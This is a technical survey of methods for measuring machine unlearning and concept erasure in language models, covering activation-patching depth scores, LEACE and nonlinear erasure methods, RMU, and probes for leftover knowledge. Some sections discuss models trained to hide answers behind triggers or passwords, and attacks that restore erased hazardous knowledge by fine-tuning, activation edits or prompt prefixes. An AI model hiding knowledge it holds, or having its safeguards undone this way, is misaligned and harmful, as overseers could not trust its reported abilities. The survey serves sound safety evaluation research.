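In activation patching, a researcher records an activation while one model processes a text, inserts it at the same layer and position in another run, and then runs the remaining layers. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied patching to unlearned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, and restored some of their original weights, to see which changes brought the knowledge back.

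*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses patching to compute the Unlearning Depth Score, which ranges from 0 to 1. It requires three models: the full model, trained on all the data; a reference model, retrained without the forget set; and the unlearned model. All three read the same question and correct answer. The score measures the probability of the tokens that carry the fact, such as a name or a book title, given the correct words before them.

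In the first stage, Lee and colleagues take the reference model's activations at one layer and patch them into the full model at the positions where it predicts the fact. They record the average drop in the log-probability of the right tokens, Δ₁. A large drop means the full model's activations at this layer contain knowledge that the reference model's lack. They repeat this for every layer and keep the layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05.

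In the second stage, they patch in the unlearned model's activations instead and record the drop Δ₂. If unlearning removed the knowledge at that layer, Δ₂ should be about as large as Δ₁. If the knowledge is intact, Δ₂ should be near zero, because the full model can carry on as before. The score for one question is

score = Σ Δ₁ · clip(Δ₂/Δ₁, 0, 1) / Σ Δ₁

where the sums run over the layers kept in the first stage, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means that it has fallen to the level of the reference model. The final score is the average over questions.

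The table shows some of the layers for a model that Lee and colleagues had trained to reply "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. The fact in question is that an author writes historical fiction. The last column gives the result of the same calculation with the logit lens applied to the activations in place of the full model's remaining layers.

| Layer | Δ₁ (reference model) | Δ₂ (unlearned model) | Share erased, patching | Share erased, logit lens |
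|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Over all layers, the depth score is 0.209 and the logit-lens score is 0.801, so the knowledge appears mostly intact under patching but mostly erased under the logit lens. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning changed the format of the middle activations. The output layer could no longer decode them directly, but the model's later layers could still process them.

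Lee and colleagues compared the depth score with 19 other measures on a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, using the TOFU questions. The depth score was best at separating 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. Its AUROC was 0.971, against 0.947 for the best measure based on outputs and 0.927 for the logit lens. They also tested 150 models unlearned by eight methods, and the depth score was the most stable when they compressed these models or briefly retrained them on the forget set.

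A threshold of 0.77 best separated the two groups. Only two of the eight methods scored above it when each was run in the setting that did best on other measures. RMU scored 0.667 and NPO 0.619, while a method that fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know" scored 0.251. A high score can also reflect damage to the model, because clipping treats a badly damaged activation the same as one that has lost only the target knowledge. The highest-scoring method, UNDIAL (0.871), did very badly on tests of whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forget set.

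### What patching tests, and its need for a reference model

The depth score measures whether the full model can use the unlearned model's activations, not whether the unlearned model uses them itself. The rest of the full model serves as the decoder. This decoder needs no training, so it can't learn the answers from a probing dataset, but it already contains them.

*TULIP* (2026) criticises earlier patching experiments because, if the receiving model has already learned a fact, its later layers may supply it. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that the patched activation carried the fact. *TULIP* instead patches into a model that never learned the fact, and reports that, beyond a certain layer, this model turns the activation into the answer equally well. That layer varies widely between inputs.

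The first stage of the depth score partly addresses this criticism. The reference model's activations also come from reading the question, and patching them in still lowers the probability of the answer, so the full model can't always supply the fact from the question alone. However, an unlearned model starts as a copy of the full model, so its activations may suit the full model's later layers better for reasons unrelated to the fact. A check by Lee and colleagues suggests this effect is small. Models trained separately without 10% or 50% of the forget set scored 0.153 and 0.496, respectively. If differences between separately trained models caused most of the drop, both would have scored close to 1.

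Needing a reference model is a more practical limit. Training one for TOFU takes little compute because its authors are fictitious and the dataset is small. For hazardous biology, a reference model would require the full retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried the second stage alone, averaging Δ₂ over all layers and questions. This ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (a rank correlation of 0.994). Without the first stage, a developer can tell which of two unlearned models is closer to the original, but not whether either is close to a model that never had the knowledge. The evidence for this shortcut also comes only from TOFU.

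### Why present disuse does not settle the matter for hazardous knowledge

For hazardous knowledge, the concern is what someone could make the model do, including by modifying it. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which attackers restored supposedly erased knowledge by light fine-tuning or by manipulating activations, and both are possible with any open-weight model. Amnesic probing, by contrast, measures average behaviour on ordinary text with the later layers fixed. If a model doesn't use its knowledge of viruses under those conditions, that is weak evidence about what it would do after an attacker has changed it.

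Use matters more than decodability when people can interact with a model only by sending it text and reading the text it returns, because they can't extract information that never affects the output. This holds only if the model doesn't use the information under any prompt, including prompts written to defeat the unlearning, and only while nobody steals the weights or gains permission to fine-tune the model.

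Decodability isn't a reliable measure of danger. An activation that only marks a text as about virology is almost useless to an attacker, however well a probe decodes it. But one that encodes the next step of a laboratory protocol is dangerous even if the model currently refuses to state it. To compare the two risks, a developer would have to measure how much less work an attacker needs to get the protocol from the unlearned model than from one that never learned it.

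## What probes recover after LEACE and other erasure methods

LEACE makes the average activation the same for every value of a concept, but the classes can still differ in other ways. Suppose an activation has a single entry, and two equally common classes both follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for class A and 3 for class B. The averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives every activation the same score. But values far from 0 come mostly from class B. The two curves cross where

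exp(−t²/2) = ⅓ exp(−t²/18)

which gives t² = 2.25 ln 3, or t ≈ 1.57. A probe that answers "B" whenever the absolute value exceeds 1.57 is right for 88% of class A and 60% of class B, or 74% overall.

After LEACE, real activations still contain plenty of information that nonlinear probes can decode. In He and colleagues' experiment on photographs of faces, MLPs could still decode the attributes well after erasure, while linear probes did barely better than chance. Several groups have therefore tried to block nonlinear probes as well.

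### Adversarial training and kernels

In early work on adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that a fresh classifier could often recover an attribute that the adversary had failed to predict. During training, the network only has to make the current adversary fail, which it can do by encoding the attribute in a way the adversary hasn't yet learned to detect. A fresh classifier is trained on representations that no longer change, and its training can continue for as long as needed.

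Kernel methods are meant to block a whole family of nonlinear probes. They replace the activation with a longer list of functions of it, such as squares and products, and then apply a linear method to that list. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues did this for concept erasure in 2022. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, object that this protects only against probes that are linear in that list.

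The two bell curves show why. If each value x is represented by the list (x, x²), only the average of x² differs between the classes (1 for A and 9 for B), so linear erasure deletes x² and leaves x. A linear probe on x then fails, but a probe that squares x gets back to 74%. In practice, researchers use much longer lists, which makes this recovery harder but doesn't rule it out.

### LEOPARD and the matching of whole distributions

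A more ambitious aim is to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every class, so that no probe could distinguish the classes. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) attempt this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* with LEOPARD. The engineer chooses a number r, and LEOPARD learns an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions of the activation and deletes the rest.

The training objective is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar activations are within each class and between classes:

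MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are two activations from one class, b and b′ are two from the other, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two activations move apart. With the bell-shaped (Gaussian) similarity that Saillenfest and Lemberger use, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the classes A and B above, with a similarity of width 1, the three averages are 0.58, 0.23 and 0.30, so MMD² is about 0.20 even though the two classes have the same mean activation.

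Saillenfest and Lemberger found that LEOPARD struggles with strong linear signals, so they also tested a "cascaded" version that applies a form of LEACE first. They tested both versions on three datasets:

- GloVe: vectors for 21,996 words, sorted into male-biased, female-biased and neutral.
- Bias in Bios: BERT activations for 399,423 short biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions.
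- DIAL: activations of DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets, for about 176,000 tweets labelled with a sentiment and with a "race" inferred from dialect.

The comparison includes two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to spread out the activations within each class. The probes were small MLPs, and the table gives their average accuracy over five runs, with the number of dimensions LEOPARD kept in brackets.

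| What the probe predicts | Before (%) | FaRM (%) | KRaM (%) | LEOPARD (%) | Cascaded LEOPARD (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe: gender, two values | 100.0 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 57.3 (75) | 51.8 (125) | 50.0 |
| GloVe: gender, three values | 100.0 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 39.7 (75) | 36.3 (125) | 33.3 |
| Bias in Bios: gender | 99.4 | 58.8 | 56.4 | 58.8 (10) | 54.1 (50) | 53.5 |
| Bias in Bios: profession | 80.0 | 55.6 | 51.4 | 53.4 (10) | 54.1 (50) | 33.5 |
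| DIAL: race | 88.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 56.8 (15) | 57.2 (15) | 50.0 |
| DIAL: sentiment | 75.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 67.4 (15) | 70.2 (15) | 50.0 |

(Saillenfest and Lemberger give chance for sentiment as 33.3%, but the dataset has two equally common sentiments.)

All four methods bring the probes close to chance, but they remove far more than LEACE does. LEACE deletes one of BERT's 768 dimensions to stop linear probes from decoding gender. Cascaded LEOPARD deleted 718 to bring the MLP probe's accuracy on gender down to 54.1%, and accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. Keeping 150 dimensions raised profession accuracy to 65.5%, with the gender probe at 55.9%. FaRM and KRaM did better than LEOPARD on DIAL, for both race and sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's linear projection, which has to delete many dimensions to remove a concept that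 the network encodes nonlinearly.

The GloVe test gives the weakest evidence. The dataset's makers assigned the gender labels by measuring how far each word's vector extends along a "gender direction", so the labels are a linear function of the activations. A probe was therefore bound to reach 100% before erasure, and we can infer little from the test about concepts labelled independently of the vectors.

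### Obliviator and a stronger set of probes

Akbari and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had made erasure look better than it was by testing it with a single standard MLP. They tested each method in ten runs and reported the highest accuracy. Three runs used an MLP with two hidden layers, and seven used a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can learn a very irregular boundary between classes.

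With these probes, every earlier method they tested left the attribute readable. On activations from a BERT that had not been fine-tuned for the task, the probes still scored 8 points above chance for gender in Bias in Bios after the best earlier method, and 9 and 12 points above chance for race in two sets of tweets. On a BERT fine-tuned for each task, the gaps were 12 to 14 points. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's test, probes had scored within 3 points of chance on Bias in Bios after KRaM. The stronger probes probably explain part of the difference, though the two groups also trained the methods separately.

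Their own method, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence. HSIC sums the squared covariances between smooth functions f of the activation and smooth functions g of the attribute, over a complete set of such pairs. For the two bell curves, f could be a smoothed version of the absolute value. For suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the attribute are independent.

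Obliviator alternates between two steps. First, it trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the HSIC with the original activation high. Second, it finds the functions of that output that are most informative about the original activation while having no covariance with the attribute, and passes them to the next round. If labels for a useful task are available, a supervised version also preserves dependence on those labels.

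After each round, Akbari and colleagues probed for both the attribute and the task, which gives a curve of task accuracy against attribute accuracy. On all their datasets, attribute accuracy fell to chance, and task accuracy stayed above that of earlier methods. The last part of the erasure took the longest. On BERT's activations for the biographies, the unsupervised version took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

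One trial by Akbari and colleagues shows that relying on a single type of probe can be misleading. They trained a deeper network to lower HSIC in one go, without the alternating steps. The MLP probes then fell to chance, but a support vector machine was still right about 80% of the time. When they compressed the activations to fewer dimensions and retrained the MLPs, the MLPs matched the support vector machine. The original activations still contained the information, but in a form that was hard for an MLP to learn.

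### Evidence of leftover gender in the profession classifiers

The claims of near-complete erasure on Bias in Bios conflict with other figures in the same papers. If the activations were independent of gender, a profession classifier using only those activations would predict each profession at the same rate for men and women. Saillenfest and Lemberger add up the differences between these rates over the 28 professions. The total was 0.57 before erasure and 0.29 after cascaded LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, the setting in which the gender probe scored 54.1%.

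A total of 0.29 is too large to be sampling error in a test set of about 100,000 biographies, so the activations must still carry information about gender. If men and women were equally common, someone could guess a person's gender from the predicted profession alone with 57% accuracy (½ plus a quarter of the total). The groups are slightly unequal, so the comparison with 54.1% is rough, but it suggests that the profession classifier used information that the gender probe missed.

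The same doubt applies to Obliviator's figures. Akbari and colleagues report that the average difference per profession fell from 0.0204 to 0.0147 on BERT, which gives totals of 0.57 and 0.41 across the 28 professions. Unless the second figure comes from an erasure they stopped early, the claim of full erasure can't be right for this dataset. The result is much more convincing for a set of tweets labelled by whether they mention another user, where the average difference fell from 0.219 to 0.006.

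### A theorem that assumes independence

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, come closest to a nonlinear counterpart of the LEACE theorem. They train an encoder to map the activation X to an erased version Z, and a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and the concept C. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between Z and C. Because the decoder receives C separately, the encoder can drop it from Z without making the reconstruction worse.

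They assume that each activation is a function of the concept and of everything else, X = f(U, C), that different pairs (U, C) never give the same activation, and that U and C are independent. They state the result for variables with discrete values. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

and no other function of X that is independent of C holds more information about X. They call this property perfect nonlinear guardedness.

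The proof follows from the chain rule for mutual information. Z is a function of X, so I(X; Z) equals I(X, C; Z), which the chain rule splits into I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C). The first term is zero by assumption, and the second is H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C). If X can be reconstructed perfectly from Z and C, H(X | Z, C) is zero, so I(X; Z) equals H(X | C), the maximum for any erased version.

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees less than its name suggests. It assumes that Z is independent of C, which already means that no probe can read C from Z, and proves that nothing else has been lost. LEACE's formula, by contrast, produces equal averages on the fitting data, so linear guardedness on that data is proved rather than assumed. Simai and colleagues say that their guarantees describe encoders that meet the conditions, and that training may not find one. Checking whether a trained encoder meets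 them still requires probes and statistical tests.

The method seems to preserve more than its predecessors. On BERT's activations for the biographies, a classifier could still predict profession with about 74% accuracy when gender accuracy was about 56%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was about 56% with Obliviator, or 61% with its supervised version. On activations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Simai and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at 76% with gender accuracy at 57%. On a small Llama model, it kept profession accuracy at 81%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%, well above always guessing "male".

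### Conditional leakage

All these methods try to hide a concept across the whole dataset. He and colleagues point out that people who receive activations often know something else about each case, such as the label for the task the activations are meant for. They study a hospital that shares activations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so someone who knows the diagnosis can already make a good guess about the tube. They call this inference "imputation", and use "conditional leakage" for the additional information about the tube that the activations provide among patients with the same diagnosis.

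They illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional picture. For a numerical version, suppose the first entry of an activation is +1 if the lung has collapsed and −1 if it hasn't, and the second is +1 if there is a tube and −1 if there isn't. Half the patients have a collapsed lung, half have a tube, and the two entries agree for 80% of patients. The covariance of the activation with the tube label is then (0.6, 1), and LEACE reduces the activation to a single number, the first entry minus 0.6 times the second.

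| Collapsed lung | Tube | Share of patients (%) | Activation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | 10 | (1, −1) | 1.6 |
| No | Yes | 10 | (−1, 1) | −1.6 |
| No | No | 40 | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

Patients with a tube now average 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and so do patients without one, so a linear probe for the tube learns nothing. But among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube are all at 0.4 and those without are all at 1.6, so a threshold separates them perfectly. Another threshold does the same among patients without a collapsed lung. LEACE has also moved the two largest groups closer together, to 0.4 and −0.4. With some noise in the activations, these groups would overlap, and a linear classifier would confuse some treated patients with healthy ones.

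This follows from the way covariances add up. Let q be the share of patients with a collapsed lung, c₁ and c₀ the covariance of the activation with the tube among patients with and without one, μ₁ and μ₀ the average activations of these two groups, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares with a tube. Then

Cov(x, tube) = q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

LEACE makes the left side zero. If the activations still differ on average between the diagnoses, and the tube is more common with one of them, the last term isn't zero, so the covariances within the diagnoses have to cancel it. In the example (counting a tube as 1 and no tube as 0), the last term is 0.192 and both c₁ and c₀ are −0.192. An edit therefore can't linearly guard the tube both overall and within each diagnosis if it keeps a linear signal about the diagnosis.

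He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which removes only the covariances within each diagnosis. In the example, it turns the activation into (1, 0.6) for every patient with a collapsed lung and (−1, −0.6) for everyone else. The edit preserves the diagnosis, and a probe can guess the tube only from it. The engineer needs both labels to fit the edit but not to apply it.

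### Results on faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret. After LEACE, probes given the task label decoded the secret with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900 within each label, depending on the image encoder. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over guessing.

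Those figures come from the better of a linear probe and an MLP, and they mostly reflect LEACE's general weakness against nonlinear probes. With the CLIP encoder, a linear probe given the task label reached only 0.579 on average, and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of pairs. These data therefore show the linear leakage that the covariance argument predicts, but the effect is modest.

The association is much stronger in the X-ray dataset, which has 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images that show a tube, 88% also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without a tube. The table gives AUROCs for activations from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

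| What the probe predicts | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the activations alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the activations still contain information about the tube that the diagnosis doesn't provide, since probes given only the activations predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 within each diagnosis. Comparing overall AUROCs would hide this, because the probes score 0.804 and the diagnosis alone scores 0.886.

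Part of the linear probe's 0.606 comes from sampling error, because He and colleagues fitted LEACE on different patients. When they fitted it on the same activations that they released, linear probes scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The effect that the covariance argument predicts is again small. TC-LEACE more clearly benefits the task, avoiding about three quarters of the loss that LEACE causes for linear classifiers. On CelebA, where most pairs are only weakly associated, this benefit was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

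### When perfect erasure must cost useful information

LEACE barely affected the MLP that detects a collapsed lung, because it prevents only linear probes from using the link between the tube and the diagnosis. If the input were fully independent of the tube, no classifier could use that link, and some loss of accuracy would be unavoidable. The classifier would have to flag the same share s of patients with and without a tube. If the true shares with a collapsed lung are π₁ and π₀, its error rates in the two groups are at least |s − π₁| and |s − π₀|, which sum to at least |π₁ − π₀|.

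For the X-rays, that minimum is 0.77. A classifier that flagged 11% of each group would miss about 1,100 of the 1,253 collapsed lungs in patients with a tube. Erasing the concept completely must therefore lower accuracy whenever the useful label is statistically associated with the concept and the original activations predict that label perfectly. If the activations predict the label less accurately and the association is weak, it may be possible to erase the concept without lowering accuracy.

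Akbari and colleagues varied the strength of the association by changing what proportion of the "happy" tweets were in African-American English, with the reverse proportion among the "sad" ones. They used DeepMoji's activations for the tweets. The table gives the accuracy of a sentiment classifier as Obliviator removed more information about race.

| Share of "happy" tweets in African-American English (%) | Before erasure (%) | Race probe at 75% | Race probe at 65% | Race probe at 55% |
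|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80 | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

Near-complete erasure lowered accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment were not associated, and by almost 15 points when the association was strongest. Some of the larger loss was unavoidable, because the bound limits accuracy to 70% on data with the 80% skew if the two sentiments are equally common. At 60% the limit is 90%, so the bound doesn't explain the six points lost there. Akbari and colleagues attribute that loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the activations depend on each other. Collecting more representative data can reduce that part of the loss.

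They also found that erasing gender from DeepSeek's activations only slightly reduced accuracy on profession, and they infer that the trade-off may reflect how a model stores the two properties more than a real-world link between them. Better activations can reduce the loss of accuracy, but because men and women in Bias in Bios differ in their professions, no classifier working from activations that are truly independent of gender could get every profession right.

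Simai and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, since their theorem requires the concept to be independent of everything worth keeping. In a simulation, they made a four-valued concept depend increasingly on one of three hidden numbers. An MLP probe for the concept stayed near chance throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the third became steadily harder to recover as the concept depended on it more.

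## What probes recover from models unlearned with RMU

Unlike LEACE, RMU needs no label for what it removes. Researchers have used four kinds of probe to look for the removed knowledge, and two preprints from September 2026 reach opposite conclusions.

### How RMU changes a model

Li and colleagues train the model with two losses, both computed from the activations at a single layer ℓ. The forget loss uses text about the hazardous subject and measures how far each token's activation h(t) is from a fixed target:

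L_forget = average over tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

The vector u has length one. Li and colleagues draw it at random before training and never change it, and the number c sets how long the target is. The retain loss uses ordinary text and measures how far each activation has moved from its value h₀(t) in the original model:

L_retain = average over tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Training minimises L_forget + α·L_retain. Li and colleagues chose layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, and layer 15, c = 300 and α = 350 for Yi-34B. The hazardous biology text came from research papers used to write the benchmark's questions, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The training text did not include the benchmark questions.

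RMU changes only the MLPs in layer ℓ and the two layers before it. In Zephyr-7B, the other 29 of the 32 layers keep their original weights, so RMU cannot have deleted any fact stored in them. It can only stop those layers from receiving an input that would retrieve the fact.

Li and colleagues found that the length of the activations matters more than their direction. CUT, the earlier version of RMU, steered activations towards those of a "novice" in the subject, and a random target of the same length worked just as well. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have trouble processing such long activations. A likely reason is that activations are rescaled before each layer. If most of an activation's length comes from the target vector, rescaling shrinks everything else in it, including whatever identified the question.

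If the forget loss reached zero, every token of hazardous text would have the same activation at layer ℓ, and no probe at that layer could distinguish one answer from another. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proves a more general version by bounding the HSIC, a measure of dependence, between the activations and the next token by a multiple of the forget loss. A small loss therefore means that the activations are nearly independent of the next token. But Li and colleagues trained for at most 500 batches, and the method doesn't guarantee that the loss gets close to zero, especially on questions that were not in the training text.

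The table gives the accuracy Li and colleagues reported in 2024. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

| Model | WMDP biology, before (%) | WMDP biology, after (%) | MMLU, before (%) | MMLU, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

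Three older unlearning methods left Zephyr's biology score between 43.8% and 59.5% and damaged its general knowledge more than RMU did. RMU was less precise on neighbouring subjects. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions, which are harmless, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, although its college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

RMU also works less well on some other models. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's biology score only from 71.2% to 49.4%, while MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. Probing results for RMU are therefore specific to the model and settings tested.

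### The original linear-probe test

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict which of the four letters, A to D, marked the right answer. Half of the questions served for training and the other half for testing. In both biology and cybersecurity, and for each model size they tried, the probes did only slightly better than chance. (They plot these accuracies without printing them.)

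A result slightly above chance may be luck. On half of the 1,273 biology questions (about 636), random guessing will score between about 21.6% and 28.4% in 95 cases out of 100. With a separate probe for every layer, a few would probably score near the top of that range by chance. Gandikota and colleagues repeated the test and also found low accuracy at every layer after RMU.

Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially" but alters the model enough to prevent recall. Later in the paper, they write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. Both statements can be true. When the original model processes a question about a virus, it builds up an activation that identifies the virus, and MLPs in later layers use that activation to add facts about the virus. If RMU corrupts the activation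 at layer 7, those MLPs lack the input they need to add these facts. The answer is then absent from all later activations, which the probes read, but the weights that would have produced it are intact.

Predicting the letter is also a demanding test of what the model has retained, because the model must recall the fact, compare it with four options and encode the matching letter in its activations. RMU could disrupt the comparison but leave some of the recall intact, in which case the probe would fail even though the activations still contained part of the answer.

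### Reading the answers with the logit lens

Failure to read an answer from an unlearned model is more informative if the same method works on the original model. Łucki, Wei and colleagues make this comparison using the logit lens in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They applied the lens after every layer of the public version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, and took the highest-scoring of the four option letters as the answer.

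They did the same with two versions of Zephyr that they trained themselves, one with NPO and the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a standard way of training a model to prefer one response over another, in this case a refusal over the right answer. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions.

| Reading | Original (%) | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | DPO refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
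| Model's own answer | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

(The last figure is from their table of results. Their text gives 56% for DPO.)

All three treatments reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers to about the same level, but the logit lens results differed. After refusal training, the logit lens still decoded the right letter from a middle layer on nearly half of the questions, which is consistent with the model working out the answer and a later layer suppressing it. With RMU, the best layer beat the model's own answers by only 1.9 points, about the gain that choosing the best layer after seeing the scores would produce by itself. In the original model, the right answers became readable at layer 19, well after the layers that RMU edits, so RMU plausibly prevents them from forming at all.

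### A recognition probe for hidden answers

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, asks whether a probe can distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that has lost it. The method comes from a forensic technique, the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto shows the model a question with its options and records the activation at the last token of each option. A set of questions that the model knows then supplies a "recognition direction":

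w = average over known questions of (x_right − average of x_wrong)

where x_right is the activation for the right option and x_wrong stands for the activations of the wrong ones. For a new question, the probe projects each option's activation onto w and picks the option with the highest value. To count as known, the original model has to answer a question correctly with the options in every rotated order, which rules out most lucky guesses.

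This probe can learn very little biology from its training questions, because it is a single direction and needs few examples. On gemma-2-9b (an open model from Google), ten known questions were enough for it to score 0.82, compared with 0.25 for guessing. A direction fitted on the WMDP questions also scored 0.815 on MMLU, so it seems to be a general marker of the option the model takes to be right.

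The table compares models that conceal answers with models unlearned with RMU or NPO. The last column gives the probe's score on questions the model originally could not answer.

| Model | Treatment | Original model | After treatment | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | – | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| gemma-2-9b | Answers correctly only with a password | – | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
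| gemma-2-9b | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU, biology | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO, biology | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU, biology | 0.91 | 0.46 | – |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO, biology | 0.91 | 0.51 | – |

On gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored about the same after RMU as on questions the model could never answer, but its score stayed high when the model was concealing the answer. Dingeto concludes that the same probe can distinguish a model that will not answer from one that cannot.

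The evidence for gemma-2-9b is fairly good but not precise. The 95% interval around 0.39 runs from 0.30 to 0.49, about as wide as expected from 100 questions, so a modest remnant could go unnoticed. A stricter analysis that removed the advantage of choosing the best layer gave 0.300 after RMU and 0.339 for unknown questions. This shows no sign of a remnant, but the result comes from a single RMU run.

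The results on Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues and Łucki and colleagues also tested, are less favorable to Dingeto's conclusion. The recognition probe still scored 0.46 after RMU (interval 0.39 to 0.52), well above guessing and above the 0.35 for unknown questions on the other two models. Dingeto gives no such baseline for Zephyr, so part of the 0.46 may come from cues in the wording of the options. Still, the recognition probe recovered more from this model than the letter probes or the logit lens had.

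In a further experiment, Dingeto used RMU to unlearn only cybersecurity from gemma-2-9b. The cybersecurity score fell to 0.34, below the 0.42 for unknown questions, as intended. But the biology score also fell, from 0.91 to 0.68, and chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51, although neither was targeted. Dingeto correctly describes these two subjects as still readable, but the size of the drops suggests that RMU can lower the score by disturbing activations in general, without removing the facts that the questions ask about.

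Dingeto counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if not. By this definition, RMU does not clearly erase knowledge, because Łucki and colleagues found prompt prefixes that restored much of Zephyr's biology score. Dingeto acknowledges that light retraining can bring some unlearned knowledge back, and presents the probe's result as describing the model's present activations.

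### Generative probes on the biology questions

Reisizadeh and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about RMU on Zephyr-7B. They trained one of their generative probes on each hidden layer, using the WMDP biology questions. If they used all 1,273 questions, their 80% split gives about 1,018 for training and 255 for testing. Training ran for up to 50 passes through the data, but stopped early after three passes without improvement.

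Besides RMU, the tests covered NPO, a simplified version of it called SimNPO, and GradDiff, which raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The probes recovered hazardous content after all four methods. RMU had a lower multiple-choice score than SimNPO (41.6%) and NPO (42.5%), but it was substantially more vulnerable than either to the generative probes.

The size of the leak is hard to judge because the scores appear only as curves on a graph and their scale is unclear. The grades run from 1 to 4, so their average can't be below 1, yet Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the scores of three methods at the output as nearly zero. They may have rescaled the grades, but they don't explain how.

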